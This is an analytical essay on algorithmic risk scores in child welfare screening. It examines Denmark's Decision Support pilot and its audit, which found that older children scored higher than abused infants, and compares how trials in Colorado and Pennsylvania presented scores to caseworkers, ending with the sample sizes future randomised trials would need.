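Danish municipalities must judge within 24 hours whether a referred child is in acute danger, and then assess the risk more broadly. They received about 138,000 referrals in 2019, 42 per cent more than in 2015. To help, researchers at Aarhus University and VIA University College built a tool called Decision Support, inspired by Allegheny County's. It gave each child a score from 1 to 10, coloured from green to red. Caseworkers in Silkeborg and Hjørring tried it between November 2018 and February 2019.

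The social workers used the score only on referrals that the municipality had already dealt with, according to the developers' *Projektbeskrivelse for forskningsprojektet Underretninger i fokus* (2023), so their ratings could not affect a family. That may have made them more willing to experiment with the score, or less willing to question a decision that was already final.

*Failing Our Youngest* (Hansen, Sinatra and Sekara, 2024), the audit of the tool, draws on an account by a researcher who watched and interviewed the caseworkers. Caseworkers changed their rating after seeing the score in 21 per cent of cases, or about 44 referrals. One caseworker rated a sixteen-year-old reported for committing a crime at 4, then raised the rating to 8 after seeing a score of 10. Another rated a two-year-old reported for suspected neglect at 9 and kept that rating after seeing a score of 1. Most revisions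 were probably smaller than that four-point increase. If all 44 had been four points in the same direction, the average rating would have moved by more than 0.8 points, which is more than a marginal change.

The two scales also differed. The developers set the cut-offs so that each score covered a tenth of referrals, but caseworkers rated about half of the children 5, 6 or 7 and seldom used the ends of the scale. A caseworker who thought a child was among the tenth at greatest risk might well have rated that child 8. So the caseworker who raised a rating from 4 to 8 after seeing a score of 10 may have accepted the score completely.

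In interviews, caseworkers were open to using statistics and said they could use help with the number of referrals, but they wanted a clearer definition of risk. They first ask whether a child is safe now, and then what will happen in the long run if nobody helps the family. They doubted that one number could cover both. The developers had not involved caseworkers in building the model, and Hansen and colleagues add that the caseworkers lacked the information and training to judge how well it worked.

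### What a second rating can show

Because the same caseworker rates the same referral twice, differences between caseworkers and between families cannot explain a change. Researchers who study advice often measure the response as the share of the distance that a person moves towards the advice:

w = (second rating − first rating) / (score − first rating)

For the caseworker who moved from 4 to 8 after seeing a 10, w is 4/6, or about 0.67. For the one who stayed at 9, it is 0.

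Some of the changes in ratings may have had nothing to do with the score, since people can change their minds when asked the same question twice. Researchers could have measured this by asking caseworkers to rate some referrals again without seeing a score. The small number of caseworkers is another weakness. Each rated 16 referrals on average, so three people who revised nearly every rating could account for all 44 changes.

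The design also cannot show whether the second rating was better for the child. Suppose a midwife reports that the father of a newborn girl, Ida, is using heroin again, and nobody has reported the family before. A caseworker rates the risk at 9, then sees that the tool gives a 4. Because the score draws on thousands of past cases, the caseworker lowers the rating to 7, so w is 0.4. If 9 was right, the score has made the rating two points worse, but the study would record only that the caseworker responded to the score.

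Researchers could have checked what later happened to the children, but only 44 ratings were revised, too few to learn much from. If one child in eight came to harm, that would be five or six children.

### A truant and an abused baby

Hansen and colleagues obtained the model's formula through a freedom of information request, and they say it is the version caseworkers used in the pilot. The two-year-old's score supports this, because the formula gives a 1 to a child of that age with no recorded history. The developers declined to share their code or test results, and privacy rules prevented the auditors from seeing the training data.

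The formula has nine inputs. In ordinary units, it is approximately

total = −0.035 + 0.011 × age + 0.012 × R₉₀ + 0.033 × R₁₈₀ + 0.060 × C + 0.148 × A + 0.102 × S + 0.065 × M + 0.028 × P₅ − 0.001 × P₁

R₉₀ and R₁₈₀ are the numbers of earlier referrals in the past 90 and 180 days. C is 1 if the new referral concerns a crime by the child, A is 1 if it concerns physical or sexual abuse, and S is 1 if it concerns a parent's substance abuse. Each is otherwise 0. M is the number of measures to help the child in the past 180 days, and P₅ and P₁ are placements in the past five years and the past year. The tool then converts the total into a score from 1 to 10.

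Age matters a great deal in this formula. An earlier referral within the past 90 days adds 0.044 to the total, about as much as being four years older. Hansen and colleagues ran invented children through the formula and found that older children scored higher with the same record. They counted the new referral itself among the recent ones. The developers cannot have done so, because the children in their data averaged only 0.49 referrals in the past 90 days, and every one of them had at least the new referral. Leaving it out lowers the scores but doesn't remove the problem:

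| Child with no earlier history, and reason for the new referral | Score if the new referral counts as recent | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Newborn, parent's substance abuse | 6 | 4 |
| One-year-old, physical or sexual abuse | 8 | 6 |
| 12-year-old, skipping school | 7 | 5 |
| 17-year-old, skipping school | 9 | 8 |

Either way, a 17-year-old who skips school scores higher than a one-year-old reported as physically or sexually abused. The first row shows Ida's score of 4.

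Older children may be more likely to have the outcomes the formula was built to predict. Danish municipalities have mostly placed teenagers in care, and people report older children more often, perhaps partly because babies cannot tell anyone what is happening. But a caseworker who takes the score as a measure of danger will underestimate how much danger the youngest children are in. Hansen and colleagues call this age discrimination and advise municipalities not to use the tool.

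### The audit's other objections

The next most serious problem is the choice of outcomes. The developers counted a child as maltreated if, within 180 days, the child was placed, the municipality began a preventive measure, or somebody made a severe new referral. A severe referral could concern a crime by the child, which is not maltreatment. Preventive measures range from foster care to practical help and youth club places, so a child offered a club place might have counted as maltreated.

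Hansen and colleagues could not tell which measures the developers had included, but the formula suggests that they left many out. The formula gives 0.1175 when every input is at its average. In this type of regression, that is also the average outcome, so only about 12 per cent of referrals led to something that counted as maltreatment. Preventive measures of all kinds were much more common. In 2015, 38,391 Danish children had one, and municipalities received referrals about 56,541 children.

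The audit also criticizes the use of the same severe types of referral as both inputs and an outcome, calling it self-fulfilling. It isn't necessarily so, because a report of abuse today may be a fair guide to another within six months. But it does mean the score partly predicts re-referral, which Allegheny County dropped as an outcome from its own model.

The auditors give an example of inconsistency: the input for a placement in the past year lowers the score, while the input for one in the past five years raises it. This hardly matters, because a placement in the past year counts in both inputs and so still raises the total, by 0.027 instead of 0.028.

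Information leakage means that a model has had access to some of the data later used to test it. The developers put all their variables on a common scale, using averages from every referral, before they set aside 30 per cent for the test, so the test cases slightly influenced the model. The effect was probably tiny, because with about 120,000 referrals, leaving out the test cases would typically have changed the average age by about three days. Hansen and colleagues do cite research in which similar flaws changed the area under the curve by up to 0.35. The leakage would be more serious if the developers had split the data by referral instead of by child, because a child with two referrals could then have appeared in both the training data and the test.

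An earlier version of the model had an area under the curve of 0.75, almost the same as that of the score in Grimon and Mills's trial. A model can therefore have a respectable area under the curve and still rank particular children absurdly, especially when the outcome it predicts is a doubtful one.

### When following the score is a mistake

If a score is poor, agreement with it is no measure of success. Suppose that a caseworker's ratings are typically wrong by 1 point and the score by 3, and that their errors are unrelated and as often too high as too low. If the caseworker moves a share w of the way towards the score, the average squared error is

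(1 − w)² × 1² + w² × 3²

The average squared error is 1 if the caseworker doesn't move toward the score. It is lowest, at 0.9, when w is 0.1, and rises above 1 once w passes 0.2. If the caseworker moves halfway, it is 2.5. Even an unreliable score is therefore worth a little weight, but not much. The Danish score deserved even less weight for babies, because its errors were mostly in one direction.

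Hansen and colleagues see the 21 per cent of revised ratings as a sign of some trust in the model, while the pilot's own paper stresses how little the ratings changed. We can't tell whether either finding is good news without knowing which ratings improved. The caseworker who kept a 9 against a score of 1 was probably right, as Allegheny's screeners often were when a fault made scores too low. The one who went from 4 to 8 may have been misled, because the sixteen-year-old's age alone contributed 0.18 to the total, and a total of 0.24 is enough for a score of 10.

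The pilot's paper also expresses the hope that such tools will make assessments more "accurate and homogeneous". Assessments can become more homogeneous without becoming more accurate. If all 13 caseworkers had copied the score, they would have agreed perfectly, but all of them would have rated the truant at higher risk than the abused one-year-old.

### The developers' new model

Four months after the audit, Villumsen, Rosholm and colleagues (2024) described a replacement model in *Ethical considerations in research when building predictive risk modelling*. They do not mention the audit, but the new model addresses several of the audit's objections. It predicts only placement and ranks children against others of the same age. The tool would also list its inputs and show caseworkers which ones raised or lowered the score. Unlike the pilot's model, the new one does not use the allegations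 in the new referral.

The model's area under the curve is about 0.86, or slightly higher according to *Predictive risk modeling for child maltreatment detection and enhanced decision-making* (Rosholm, Bodilsen and colleagues, 2024). Children with high scores also had more fractures, school absence and dental problems. Among referrals that raised no concern at the time but later led to a placement, 60 per cent had scored 9 or 10, compared with the 20 per cent expected by chance. This is promising, although placement is the outcome the developers trained the model to predict.

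Because the score ranks children within their age group, a 10 means the top tenth for that age, and it can stand for a much lower chance of placement in a toddler than in a teenager. Villumsen and colleagues say their model meets a fairness standard under which children with the same score have the same placement rate in every group. The model cannot meet that standard across age groups if teenagers with a 10 are placed more often than toddlers with a 10.

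### Why the field trial never took place

The developers had planned a second pilot and then a randomised trial that would link caseworkers' decisions to what happened to the children, which the first pilot had not done. In June 2022 they gave up testing on real cases because independent legal experts had questioned whether such tests were lawful, according to *Notat om ændringer i projekt Underretninger i fokus* (2022), a note from TrygFondens Børneforskningscenter, the Aarhus research centre behind the project.

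Their main worry was that the tool would collect too much information. It uses the same list of facts for every child, and nobody judges whether the case requires them. For example, if a school reported a teenager only for absence, the tool might still look up placements from years before. The law firm Poul Schmith, legal adviser to the Danish state, disagreed and saw no need to change the tool. But it warned that its view might change, because nobody had yet put a specific criticism in writing. The developers expected a new Children's Act in April 2023 and assumed they would have to test the tool in its existing form before then. They did not expect to settle the legal question in time.

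Hansen and colleagues report that nobody told the families in the first pilot about the algorithm or let them opt out. According to the project's documents, asking for consent would have made the tool unusable.

The project turned to workshops in which caseworkers tried the tool on invented cases. This avoids the legal problem, and researchers could even show false scores to see who notices, but they cannot check a child's later safety because the cases are invented. Aalborg University's entry for Nirmalarajan and Berg's *Lessons learned from a sandbox experiment* (2024) lists the project as ending in December 2024, with an article on the workshops following in May 2025.

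Another Danish municipality, Gladsaxe, near Copenhagen, had already shelved a plan to detect vulnerable children by combining data about families. *Making sense of decision support systems* (Jørgensen and Nissen, 2022) describes a tool Copenhagen developed to flag urgent referrals based on their text. Its developers trained it on about 15,000 old referrals and caseworkers' judgments of whether each was urgent, so it learns to reproduce those judgments, including the mistaken ones.

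In an essay on artificial intelligence in Danish public services, Ratner and Jørgensen write that some projects have been postponed and others dropped, often because they lacked a legal basis. The law has not become much clearer since. Villumsen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the legality of their tests was still under debate. In 2025, the Danish government's taskforce on artificial intelligence named unclear or outdated legal rules as a major obstacle, according to Küçüksu and Olsen.

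## Which design choices could explain the different results

High scores led staff to act in some places but changed very little in others. Agencies introduced their scores in different ways, which may explain part of the difference.

| Place | Who decides | Stage | When the score appears | Score or default | What the score leaves out | How access varied | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
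| Douglas County, Colorado | Team | Screening | After a first decision | Score | The new allegation | At random, by team and day | Few decisions changed |
| Second Colorado county | Team | Screening | After someone reads out the allegation | Score | The new allegation | At random, by household | Slightly fewer hospital visits linked to maltreatment |
| Northampton County, Pennsylvania | Supervisor | Closing reports, perhaps also investigations | With the case records | Score | Criminal history | At random | More placements and services for high-risk children, fewer re-referrals |
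| Western county | Team | Screening and choice of track | During the meeting | Score, colour and risk category | The new allegation | Mornings only | Small, uncertain changes |
| Allegheny County, Pennsylvania | Screener and supervisor | Screening | After the call | Default at high scores, later also at low ones | The caller's own words | Launch date, faulty scores | More investigations of high scorers |
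| Two Danish municipalities | One caseworker | Practice on closed referrals | After a first rating | Score | Most details of the referral | Same person, before and after | Ratings changed little |

The three counties where teams screen referrals are more alike than they appear in the last column. The score did not clearly move many investigations from low scorers to high scorers in any of them. Grimon and Mills found the fall in harm in the second Colorado county only because they had hospital records, which the studies of the other two counties did not use. Pennsylvania is different because staff there took more action on high-scoring families.

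A significant result in one county and none in another is also weak evidence that the counties differ. Suppose that Douglas County had measured the same harm index with the same standard error, 0.025, and found no effect at all. The gap between the two counties would be 0.05, with a standard error of

√(0.025² + 0.025²) ≈ 0.035

That is only 1.4 standard errors, and chance often produces gaps of that size.

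### Screening a report or handling a case

A Colorado screening team can send an investigator but cannot remove a child. A score can affect foster care placements more directly if it reaches people who are already handling the case, which may be why placements rose in Northampton. This explanation fits Baron's description of the Northampton tool in StateScoop's *Why don’t more child welfare agencies use predictive risk models?* as "kind of nudging the supervisor and the workers" to pay attention to a family, without telling them what to do. But Northampton also differs in leaving the decision to a supervisor instead of a team, and the second Colorado trial could have missed an increase in placements of nearly 50%.

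A much larger study covers scores that staff see during investigations. In *Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children*, Eiermann (2024) matched more than a million investigations from before and after agencies in 121 counties adopted such tools. Confirmations of maltreatment fell by about 1 per cent overall. They fell among low-risk children and among Black and Hispanic children, but rose among high-risk children and poor children.

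The most common of these tools, Eckerd Rapid Safety Feedback, flags any child with a predicted chance above 50 per cent of another maltreatment finding within a year. The caseworker then reviews the evidence from home visits in depth, and a supervisor reads the file independently. The extra confirmations of maltreatment among high-risk children resemble the extra placements and services in Northampton. Eiermann found no fall in later confirmed maltreatment, so the evidence on safety is less encouraging.

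The 121 counties belong to only eight states, and the state usually chooses the tool and the starting date, so the counties are not 121 separate tests. Any other reform a state made at the same time could have caused part of the change. The effects also varied between counties. Some of that variation is probably chance, but local habits may matter too, because counties in the same state generally had the same scores and the same rules about what a high score triggers.

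The stage at which staff see a score also affects how much it can reduce racial gaps. Eiermann cites an estimate by Baron and other colleagues that decisions during investigations account for 81 per cent of the unwarranted racial gap in placements, meaning the gap between children in similar danger, and that screening accounts for 19 per cent. A score that only hotline staff see can directly affect only the part that arises at screening.

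### Before or after the first decision

Douglas teams saw the score after making a first decision, while teams in the second Colorado county saw it before they deliberated. Both counties follow the same state rules, use a similar model and decide in teams, so timing is the most promising explanation for any real difference between them. People who have just announced a decision have a reason to defend it, and the Douglas teams often defended theirs.

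Douglas County tried both timings in its four-week rehearsal, but each two-week period would have produced only about 125 referrals. With so few, the share screened in would have had to differ by at least about 12 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant.

An experiment with lawyers suggests that people can still change their judgment after committing to an answer. In *Child welfare predictive risk models and legal decision making*, Trail (2024) recruited about 250 people, mostly lawyers with experience of child welfare or juvenile cases, but also ten judges. They read two cases based on real disputes in Texas and rated on a six-point scale how likely they would be, as the judge, to remove the child. They then saw a risk score, randomly set to low, medium or high, and answered again. Among people who had given the same first answer, those who saw a high score then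 rated removal 0.6 to 0.9 points higher than those who saw a low one. Their confidence in their answers hardly changed.

Participants saw a randomly assigned score, so this design can separate the score's effect from ordinary second thoughts, which the Danish pilot could not do. But the survey made the score unusually persuasive. It described the tool as 90 per cent accurate, and participants had no colleagues to discuss the score with and no family file to check it against. Trail also concludes that even a medium score pushes lawyers towards removal. However, it compared them with people who saw a low score, which may have pushed those people away from removal, and it had no group that answered twice without seeing a score to test this.

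Trail cites a 2021 report by Fitzpatrick and Wildeman on the Douglas trial, in which teams with the score investigated more of the children who scored above the median and fewer of those below it. Eiermann and colleagues describe a weaker response in their later account of the same trial. If the earlier report is right, displaying the score late reduced its effect less than the recordings suggest.

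### A score or a default

Allegheny is the only one of these places where the default is to investigate, and it had the largest change in decisions. But the county also changed its model and its home-visit policy during the same years, and it has no decision teams.

The faulty scores allow a better comparison because it is within one county. Staff investigated about as often when the fault hid the mandatory notice as when the notice appeared, so the notice seems to have added little before 2018. Under the later protocols, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, the software fills in the decision, which stands unless a supervisor changes it. That may be why staff followed the later default more often, although by then they had also had more time to learn which families score high.

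Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that agencies like the western county could presume an investigation for every high-risk or very-high-risk referral, and require a team to give reasons for closing one. They are less worried about staff automatically deferring to the score in such agencies, because a group discusses each referral. However, about 35 per cent of the children whom teams discussed were in those two categories, and teams screened in only 42 per cent of all children. If the number of investigations stayed the same and teams never overrode the presumption, the rule would take up more than four-fifths of investigations, leaving few for serious first allegations about families with low scores.

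An alternative is a flag that triggers a second review, as in the Eckerd tool. The review takes some of a supervisor's time but does not commit the agency to a home visit.

### Facts that the score leaves out

Grimon and Mills think it helped that their county's score was calculated without the new allegation. Caseworkers knew they had information the tool lacked, so they had a reason to keep using their own judgement.

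There is also a statistical advantage. Daniel's score of 15 meant a 14 per cent chance of placement. Suppose that, among children with this score, allegations like his are three times as common for those who will enter foster care as for those who will not. A team can then combine the score with the allegation by multiplying the odds:

(0.14 / 0.86) × 3 ≈ 0.49

Odds of 0.49 correspond to a probability of about 33 per cent. If the model had already used the allegation, the tool would have shown 33 per cent to begin with. A team that did not know this might multiply the odds by 3 again and end up at 59 per cent. Leaving the allegation out of the score prevents teams from counting it twice, but they can still make that mistake with family history, which they read in the file and which the score also summarises.

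Leaving the allegation out of the risk score cannot explain why the second Colorado county had better results than Douglas, because both counties leave it out, as does the western county. In Douglas, the omission gave teams a convenient reason to dismiss scores they disagreed with.

Leaving out information may also make a score less accurate, though Grimon and Mills report that the model in their Colorado county had an area under the curve of 0.76, compared with 0.72 for Allegheny's, which uses more kinds of data. The Colorado model's builders had records from a whole state, not one county, so the comparison does not show that the extra data were useless. Some missing facts would lower a family's score. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) reviews research that criticises these tools for focusing on a family's problems and neglecting its strengths.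 If Daniel's grandmother could take the children on the nights his mother goes out, a caseworker would have to add that fact.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, pooled 106 experiments covering many kinds of task. On average, people working with an AI system did worse than the better of the two alone, particularly when the task was to make a decision. The combination did better when people alone were more accurate than the system. Grimon and Mills see their result as consistent with this, because the caseworkers they studied had expertise that the tool lacked and knew they had it. But nobody knows whether those caseworkers or the score would be more accurate alone, so it is unclear which pattern applies. The pooled experiments also date from mid-2023 or earlier, and AI systems have improved greatly since.

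Language models can now read the case notes that older risk scores leave out. *The Accuracy Trap* (2026) describes risk scores based on 37,201 case notes about 583 families in Toronto. A family's score is the share of its notes that do not fit the goals the agency set for the family. The study examines how such scores interact with the allocation of scarce help, not whether caseworkers make better decisions when they see them. If agencies adopt such scores, staff will need to know which facts the scores already reflect.

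### A team or one person

Colorado requires decision teams, so comparing teams with individuals in these studies largely means comparing Colorado with Pennsylvania and Denmark. Teams could use scores better or worse than individuals do. A group may know more about a family and notice when somebody misreads a score, but its members can also persuade each other to disregard an unwelcome score that a supervisor working alone could act on.

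Grimon and Mills looked at whether team size mattered. Most teams in their trial had four to six members. The score seemed to reduce harm more in larger teams, but the difference could easily be due to chance. If half the children had larger teams and half had smaller ones, the standard error of the effect would be about 0.035 in each half and 0.05 for the difference between them. The difference would have to be about 0.10, twice the score's average effect, to be statistically significant.

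Larger teams showed greater gains in equity on some measures. This fits a 2023 experiment by Chiang and colleagues on predicting reoffending, which Grimon and Mills cite as evidence that groups using AI tend to make fairer decisions than individuals. However, the trial included 170 Black children, and dividing them by team size and by access to the score would leave only about 40 in each group. The county also did not set team sizes at random. More people may have been free to attend on quiet days, when each family got more attention anyway.

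The western county could provide a closer comparison. Its teams have one hour to discuss referrals, and on busy days the lead supervisor decides alone on any they do not reach. If the order of the agenda is arbitrary, those referrals should resemble the ones the team discussed that day. Researchers could then compare how closely the supervisor and the team follow the score, provided the records show who made each decision.

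### A number, a percentage or a word

Colorado teams ignored the percentages displayed beside their scores, but neither county tried showing either one alone. Percentages might make teams less willing to investigate, because 14 per cent sounds low while a score of 15 for the same child sounds high. They could also make the middle of the scale more useful, because a team can compare a percentage with the county average.

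Words and colours may influence people more than either kind of number. Trail's survey labelled each score "low", "medium" or "high" to prevent misunderstanding. A score of 10, labelled medium, led to different answers from a low score, whereas teams in Douglas disregarded scores of 8 and 12. The evidence for colours is weaker, because decisions in the western county rose at only one of the four boundaries between colours.

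The second Colorado trial provides some evidence that the score's value mattered, and that opening the tool did more than remind teams to consider the family's history. Teams opened the tool for control families too, and wrote down that there was no score. For 11 per cent of the children in the group with scores, the team tried to see the score but found it temporarily unavailable. Those children fared about as well as the control group. But there were only about 280 of them, so the standard error is at least 0.06, and the comparison cannot rule out a benefit as large as the trial's main effect.

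### Training and practice

Douglas caseworkers knew little about their tool even after training. In the second Colorado county, the training included examples of when not to follow the score. At the end of the trial, supervisors there still remembered that the tool summarised only a family's past.

Better training might explain why those teams used the score well, but so might experience. The Douglas recordings were made soon after the launch, while the supervisors in the other county had used their tool for 17 months. If experience mattered much, the benefit to children should have grown during the trial. Grimon and Mills divided the children into four equal groups by the date of their first referral. Harm fell by similar amounts in the first three groups and did not fall in the last, for which they had only a few months of hospital records. The standard error for each group was about 0.05,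 which is too large to rule out that the benefit doubled or disappeared over that time.

An agency could test the effect of training separately by randomly choosing which staff take a refresher course first. It would have to keep trained and untrained staff in different teams for a while so that they don't teach each other.

### How many children a trial would need

Each place adopted its design choices as a package, so several explanations fit the results equally well. Studying another county with its own package would do little to show which choice made the difference. To isolate the effect of one choice, an agency has to vary it at random and keep everything else the same.

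The difficulty is the number of children. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample, and the second Colorado trial had a standard error of 0.025 with 4,681 children. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference d at the 5 per cent level, d has to be about 2.8 standard errors. The number of children required is therefore

N = 4,681 × (2.8 × 0.025 / d)²

Detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations in the harm index requires about 9,200 children, and detecting a difference of 0.025 requires about 37,000. At the Colorado county's enrollment rate, this would take almost three years in the first case and eleven in the second. The larger sample is the more realistic target, because a difference of 0.05 between two versions of a tool would be as large as the estimated difference between having the tool and not having it.

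### A direct test of two displays

Suppose several agencies run the same trial. A computer randomly assigns each household one of two screens at its first referral and uses the same screen for any later ones. One screen shows "15 out of 20", and the other shows that 14 in 100 children with similar records entered foster care within two years. Either screen appears just after somebody reads the allegation aloud. Every family gets a score in one of these forms, so no agency has to withhold a tool it believes in.

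A trial in one county could detect a large effect on decisions. To detect a rise from 30 to 40 per cent in the share of high-scoring families investigated, researchers would need about 350 such families for each screen. If 28 per cent of families score high (16 or more), that means about 2,500 families in total, slightly fewer than the number of referrals in the second Colorado trial. But harm fell in that trial without any such rise, so a trial that measured only investigations could miss the effect that matters most.

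To measure effects on harm to children, the agencies would have to pool their results. Ten counties that each enrolled children as fast as the Colorado county would reach 37,000 children in a little over a year, and would then need time to follow them. There is a precedent in criminal justice, where the Utah bail trial run by Imai and colleagues was part of a series with similar randomised designs at all the sites. The ten jurisdictions that won federal pilot grants could do the same if they agreed to use their scores for the same decision.

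The same trial could also test timing without enrolling more children. The computer would separately assign the screen to appear before or after the team's first decision, and each child would count in both comparisons. This works well if the same screen is better at both times. Testing whether timing changes the screen's effect would take about four times as many children to detect an effect of the same size.

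The comparison of screens would still have a problem, because the same teams would see both and soon learn that a score of 15 means about 14 per cent. The two screens would then differ less in practice. A test of timing is less vulnerable to this, because seeing one family's score early does not reveal the next family's. An agency that can test only one choice should probably test timing.
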